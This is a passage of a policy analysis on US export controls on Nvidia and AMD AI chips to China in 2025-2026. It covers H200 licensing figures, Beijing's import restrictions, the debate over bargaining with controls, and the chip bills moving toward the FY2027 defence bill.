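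Feith's third figure was the number of H200s China had received as of April, which was zero according to a CNBC report of 1 May that he cited. He partly credited BIS's "relatively restrictive" licensing, but thought resistance in Beijing might explain as much. Some officials there may have wanted Chinese laboratories to use Huawei chips, and others may have been holding out for Blackwells.

### Whether sales slow Huawei

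Nvidia and the White House believed that selling chips would protect America's lead. Every Nvidia chip a Chinese company buys is potentially a lost sale for Huawei, which then has less money for research. Chinese developers also keep writing for Nvidia's software, so Huawei's software improves more slowly. In April 2026 Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Sacks wanted to judge each control by whether it increased America's share of the world market, and he feared that in five years much of the developing world might be running DeepSeek models on Huawei hardware.

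Feith replied that China had come to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and drones without comparable American controls on those industries. He argued that Beijing wanted self-reliance in chips anyway, and that selling to China would "subsidize" the effort. He also said that market share in chips was only one part of the competition, because Chinese companies with more Nvidia chips could train better models, build stronger cloud services and sell both to the same developing countries that concerned Sacks.

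His history shows that China does not need export controls to spur it on, but it does not rule out that they spur China on further, as the Jefferies analysts concluded in 2025. Feith's clearest example of a control that worked is also a ban on machines. The Netherlands has withheld extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools, which print the finest circuits, since 2019. The United States could sell China finished chips and continue to withhold the machines.

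If Huawei is short of factory capacity rather than customers, it will sell every chip it can make anyway, and H200 sales will add to China's total instead of taking business from Huawei. The production estimates and Yao's remark about capacity both suggest that this is the case, which weakens Nvidia's argument about lost sales. Its argument about software is stronger, because developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have to make Huawei's work, and that helps the developers who come after them. But the H200 may not have been necessary to keep developers on Nvidia's software. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export limits.

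By late 2026 the best Chinese models were only a few months behind the best publicly available American ones. This is a difficulty for Pottinger and Feith's argument, because one would expect a bigger gap if compute decides the race and Huawei makes 1% or 2% of what America does. But Chinese developers also had smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and older Nvidia chips that they had bought legally. Feith also accused them of "distillation", which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A model's test scores are also a poor guide to how many users its developer can serve or how many experiments it can run for the next version, and a compute shortage might show up there first.

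The scores don't support Nvidia's side either. Very few H200s had reached China by then, so the sales can hardly explain how good the models are and had no real chance to slow Huawei.

### Licences and deliveries

The United States approved far more chips than China let in. On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the Commerce Department's licensing figures, which the Associated Press reported in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026). As of 11 May, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had approved 879,868 Nvidia H200s and roughly comparable AMD MI325X chips for companies with Chinese ties, across 21 applications. That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips Nvidia and AMD had requested.

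An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have given China more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled through 2025. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon has identified all four companies as having ties to the Chinese military. BIS approved the sales despite those ties, although this does not show that the military would have used the chips.

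*The Information* reports in "U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China" that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. A BIS spokesperson defended the licensing as transparent to Congress and pointed to the security requirements in the January rule.

On 14 July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but the companies had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

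Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November because Beijing would not approve large imports (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026). Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should prefer Chinese chips for inference. Demand was strong, with an eight-chip H200 server costing more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year before.

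Beijing was treating the H200 much as Wei had described, as a supplement while Chinese chipmakers caught up. Pottinger's forecast was more accurate than Lutnick's on this point. Beijing's approach also did more to keep the chips out than Congress or the letter-writers did.

On 17 November Kress told investors that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, and that it was no longer shipping them (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). The sales were about 2% of Nvidia's reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter. They can account for only a small part of the Hong Kong stock, since 600,000 chips for $2.4 billion would be $4,000 each. Kress, who was standing in as chief executive after Huang's resignation, did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that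 the older chips needed no further restrictions. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November (Stanciuc's *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*, 2026).

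## The case against trading export controls, and the June 2026 letter to Congress

The signers of the July 2025 letter to Lutnick, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published, objected to the H20 sales and to the reason for them. "This is not a question of trade," they wrote. "It is a question of national security." Their objection rests on the general principle that a government should not give up security controls to get something in commercial talks. Some critics held to this principle more strictly than others.

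### Who objected to bargaining

Democrats in Congress objected most bluntly to trading export controls. On 27 July 2025, Krishnamoorthi and Meeks wrote to Lutnick that "Export controls are not bargaining chips, and they should not be treated as such" (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). On 29 October, the day before Trump met Xi in Busan, twelve Democratic senators wrote to the president that export controls, investment safeguards and security partnerships "must not be on the negotiating table" (Office of Senator Cortez Masto, 2025). Their letter also covered Taiwan, TikTok and the screening of Chinese investment in the United States.

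The July signers wrote only about AI chips, and their later statements allow for some changes to export controls. Feith criticised the administration in June 2026 for dropping a rule under Chinese pressure, but he also thought the administration had some good reasons to stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, signed a letter in August 2026 that called advanced compute a source of "enormous economic advantages we should not trade away". In another letter, sent in June 2026, Feith, Hammond and others opposed selling China high-end chips that its own companies could not make. That test would allow more sales as Chinese chipmakers improved, regardless of what Beijing offered in return.

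### The steps of the argument

For their legal argument, Krishnamoorthi and Meeks quoted the passage in which Congress declared that controls are meant to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential and so harm US security. They concluded that using controls as commercial leverage undermined this purpose. But the same passage also allows controls that significantly further US foreign policy, which could include persuading a rival to release vital minerals.

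Their argument about procedure was stronger. Congress expects several departments to weigh the evidence before the government changes a control. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks cited a *New York Times* report that Trump had decided to allow sales of the H20 by the end of an hour-long meeting with Huang. They reasoned that if the report was right, he had probably not consulted the responsible secretaries.

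American controls on chipmaking machines work only if two allies, the Netherlands and Japan, adopt similar ones, which reduces their companies' sales. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, expects to earn about 20% of its revenue in China this year (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). A Dutch minister might hesitate to give up some of those sales for security if Washington could later trade its own controls for magnets.

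Krishnamoorthi and Meeks predicted that allies would question American sincerity. That is plausible, but they named no government that had refused a request for this reason. Feith said in June 2026 that negotiations with allies over machines had not yet produced results, but he did not blame the H20 deal for this.

Bargaining may also encourage Beijing to find new sources of pressure, as the July signers had warned. If China can get a chip released by withholding magnets, it might withhold something else to get a better one. By October, according to press reports that the senators cited, Beijing wanted looser security restrictions on its investments in the United States and a formal American statement opposing Taiwan's independence. These demands fit the warning, but the H20 deal did not necessarily cause them, since Beijing had also tried to bargain over controls with earlier administrations.

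Finally, a halt in exports would hurt American magnet buyers sooner than Chinese chip buyers. Washington can stop future chip sales, but delivered chips keep working for years, so a Chinese AI company could go on training models with the ones it has. Beijing can stop issuing magnet permits at any time. It cannot take back magnets it has already shipped, but an American factory that needs a steady supply would soon run short.

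### The Affiliates Rule

The H20 is an imperfect test of the argument about incentives, because Beijing had suspended magnet exports during a tariff war, not to get the chip released. The Affiliates Rule is a better test because, by Feith's account, Washington withdrew that security measure after Beijing threatened to retaliate.

Because the Entity List covers only the organisations it names, a listed Chinese company can buy American goods through a subsidiary until BIS lists the subsidiary too. In 2025 the Commerce Department briefly tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which would have automatically extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by a listed party. If a listed chipmaker owned 60% of a trading company in Malaysia, for example, an American supplier would have needed a licence to sell to the trading company even if BIS did not know it existed.

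Feith told the Senate Banking Committee that the administration shelved the rule after Beijing's threat. BIS then had to find and list such subsidiaries one at a time. Feith added that BIS was on course to make fewer additions to the list in 2026 than in any other year of the past decade, so individual listings were not making up for the missing rule.

This supports the July signers' fear that Beijing would learn to use pressure against controls. It does not show that refusing to bargain would have saved the rule, because China's hold on rare earths let it retaliate powerfully whether or not Washington had ever allowed H20 sales. A government that refused to trade its controls would still have had to decide how much retaliation it could bear.

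Giving up the Affiliates Rule was also safer than allowing a shipment of chips, because the department could reinstate the rule later. But the department could not recover anything that subsidiaries had bought in the meantime.

### The case for bargaining

Bessent gave the simplest defence of the July 2025 deal when he said of China, "They had things we wanted. We had things they wanted." Krishnamoorthi and Meeks quoted the remark against him. He treated controls as one part of a wider negotiation. A control that Washington will never relax may still protect the United States, but it gives Beijing no reason to offer anything in return.

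The minerals Washington wanted were themselves a security matter. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks described critical minerals as a known weakness of the American defence industry. If a shortage threatened weapons production, the H20 deal set one security interest against another, and the principle that security comes before trade does not settle which should prevail. That requires comparing the harm from the chips with the harm from the shortage, which neither the July signers nor the two Democrats did. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks fairly criticised the administration for being unprepared for the shortage, but that criticism does not address how the United States could have obtained magnets in July 2025.

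Lutnick has argued instead that restraint on controls keeps relations with China calm. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) describes an Oval Office meeting on 5 November 2026 about companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to its unnamed sources, Lutnick warned that new controls on these companies "will start a trade war with China". Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and two other senior officials wanted to go ahead, and Lutnick was told that China was already doing what he feared.

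The sources also alleged that Trump had approved action three times since May and that Lutnick had stalled it. A Commerce Department spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick at an earlier meeting that day, and would not immediately comment on the other allegations. If the account is right, fear of retaliation was delaying action against suspected evasion of controls that nobody had offered to trade, and Bessent's part shows that an official can be willing to bargain over one control and still want to enforce the others.

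Little evidence suggests that chip sales made US-China relations more stable. Beijing threatened retaliation over the Affiliates Rule only months after the H20 deal. It also discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, so it may not have valued the concession highly. If so, Washington would have given up little by allowing the sales, but they would also have been unlikely to persuade Beijing to keep relations stable.

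A narrower principle would avoid most of these objections. Washington could bargain with measures it had openly imposed as countermeasures, such as the May 2025 licence requirement for chip-design software, but keep controls it had justified by citing a danger until that danger changed. The H20 deal would violate this principle, because officials bargained with a control they had justified by citing a danger. The principle would also require Beijing and US allies to believe Washington about which measures were countermeasures and which addressed a danger, and the H20 deal made that harder.

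### The June 2026 letter

By the summer of 2026, the campaigners were trying to limit which export controls the administration could trade away. FDD Action, an advocacy group that favours a forceful US foreign policy, organised a letter to the leaders of both parties in Congress on 17 June. In the letter, *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), 22 signers asked for five measures in the annual defence bill.

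Seven of the signatories had also signed the July 2025 letter: Feith, Tobin, Montgomery, Hammond, James Mulvenon, Craig Singleton and Michael Sobolik. McGuire, who had joined the campaign that autumn, signed again. Pottinger, Carson and Cass did not, although Eric Gastfriend signed for Carson's organisation. Only two people listed a former civilian government post: Carrie Filipetti, once a deputy assistant secretary of state, and Josh Hodges, a former national security adviser to the Speaker of the House. Most of the others signed as staff of think tanks and campaign groups.

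The June signers wanted Congress to deal with several ways China could get computing power or copy American models, whereas the July signers had written about one chip. The bill names below come from FDD Action's *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions* (2026), and the last column is based on Faisal's report of 4 December.

| Bill | What the signers wanted | Place in the defence bill |
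|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Congressional review of advanced AI chip exports, as for arms sales | Leaders agreed to include it |
| Remote Access Security Act | A ban on Chinese-linked organisations renting advanced American compute through the cloud | Not one of the three bills, but the AI OVERWATCH Act has language on remote access |
| Chip Security Act | Checks on where exported chips are, and reports of possible diversion | Leaders agreed to include it |
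| MATCH Act | Allied controls on chipmaking machines that match American ones | Leaders agreed to include it, with softer rules on servicing |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Penalties for distillation of American models | Not one of the three bills |

The MATCH Act deals with a gap in the controls on chipmaking machines. China cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography tools, but it has older deep ultraviolet ones. The signers wrote that Huawei could use these to get capable but less efficient chips, and that Chinese memory makers could use them to take business from American and allied companies. They blamed the gap mainly on looser controls in allied countries.

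The June signers went further than the July signers on military use, where the July signers had mostly made predictions. They wrote that restricted American chips had turned up in Chinese military systems, citing reports by the *New York Times* and CNBC. They also acknowledged that some of the restricted chips in China had been smuggled or stolen. This evidence supports the Chip Security Act better than it supports a limit on licensed sales, because smuggling could continue even if Congress blocked every H200 licence.

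### How the AI OVERWATCH Act would work

The AI OVERWATCH Act would most directly affect bargaining, because it would take some decisions about chip sales away from the president. Jim Banks, the Republican senator behind the GAIN AI Act, sponsored it in the Senate. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a 14 July press release from his office, sets out the bill's main terms.

Sales of the most advanced chips to China and other countries of concern would be illegal for 18 months. Faisal reports that this would cover Blackwell-class chips. For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that a sale would not:

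- undermine American supply or divert manufacturing capacity;
- break existing rules on who may use the chips and for what;
- help unauthorised parties to use the chips remotely.

The department would also have to license each of these exports individually. Congress would then have 30 days to block a licence, according to Faisal.

Suppose a president wanted to offer Blackwell chips to Beijing in exchange for minerals. Under the rules in force in late 2026, the administration could do so by changing its own policy, as it did for the H200, but under the Act the president would have to persuade Congress to change the law or wait for the ban to expire. An American negotiator could then truthfully tell Beijing that the president could not authorize the sales alone.

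Congress would have less control over sales of H200-class chips. To overrule the executive, it generally has to pass a measure that the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A president could therefore probably still allow sales of these chips, but only after justifying each licence to Congress.

Banks presented the Act as writing Trump's own policy into law. This is accurate for Blackwell chips, which Trump had said should not go to China. But while the policy was only announced, Trump could change it during talks, and the Act would prevent him from doing so for a year and a half.

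### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Act by 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026, a week after Pottinger's testimony. The committee approved the Chip Security Act unanimously in March and the MATCH Act by 36 to 8 in April, but support in the full Congress was harder to turn into law.

Banks announced in July that he had "secured" the Act's place in the Senate defence bill. It was in the manager's amendment, a package of changes from the bill's managers. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news report that his office reposted, was more cautious. Senate Democrats had just voted against opening debate on the defence bill, over its cost and the war with Iran. The package also shortened the proposed Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months. Much of the technology industry opposed all three chip bills, and Beijing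 denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

In August, three conservative groups urged House Republican leaders to keep the bills in the final text. Hammond, Chris Griswold of American Compass and Steve Chartan of Heritage Action signed the letter, which appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026). They quoted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan on denying compute to adversaries so that Republicans could support the bills without opposing the president.

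They also cited reports that the Chinese developer of Kimi K3 had trained the model on restricted Blackwell chips, at least partly in China. If those reports are right, the ban on Blackwell sales was already failing to keep the chips out of China. Writing the ban into law would not by itself change that, so the groups also wanted the Chip Security Act.

By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill. In *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, Cooper and Burke (2026) compared it with the Senate text, which was still the committee's version. Opponents kept trying to remove the chip measures. In November Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that Congress should leave them out to avoid harming the American AI chip industry.

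On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so Scott's approval was the last the measures needed to join the package. Negotiators expected to release the text within days, and both chambers still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three bills had a good chance of becoming law. But Congress had dropped the GAIN AI Act from the final bill a year earlier.

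### The November 2026 inquiry and rule

Scott's endorsement followed a month of revelations about chips reaching China by other routes. The revelations centred on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips. Huang resigned from Nvidia in November amid allegations about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive, and House and Senate committees began asking how Nvidia and the Commerce Department had handled suspected diversion. Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold to companies that diverted chips, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*.

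On 16 November BIS issued a rule on remote access. Until then, a Chinese company could rent time on chips in a third country without importing any (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). Feith told the Senate that the Biden administration had restricted this in its last days, but that the Trump administration undid the restriction and did not replace it at the time.

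The new rule limits chip rentals by companies headquartered in China, Russia, Iran and certain other countries, even when the chips are elsewhere. CadNews' *US Moves to Close Loophole* reports it takes effect after 90 days, but the law firm Morrison Foerster gives 19 November as the effective date, so the delay may apply to only some of the requirements.

The rule meets much of the June signers' request on remote access, but BIS can withdraw it without asking Congress, just as it could withdraw the Affiliates Rule. Rentals are also harder for regulators to detect than shipments, because nothing crosses a border and the customer may use an intermediary. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nvidia, China, and Chip Export Controls*, the introduction to a podcast with McGuire, noted that questions about enforcement remained.

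Bessent thought the government had now done enough. "The proper chip restrictions are in place," he told CNBC on 20 November. "And the remote access has been curtailed" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). He was speaking of older Nvidia chips, and his case was reasonable for those because Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China.

His answer did not deal with smuggling. Huang told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls and was strengthening its safeguards. That week, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to run software that can track its chips for US government audits (Faisal). The committee authorised a subpoena for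 Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.
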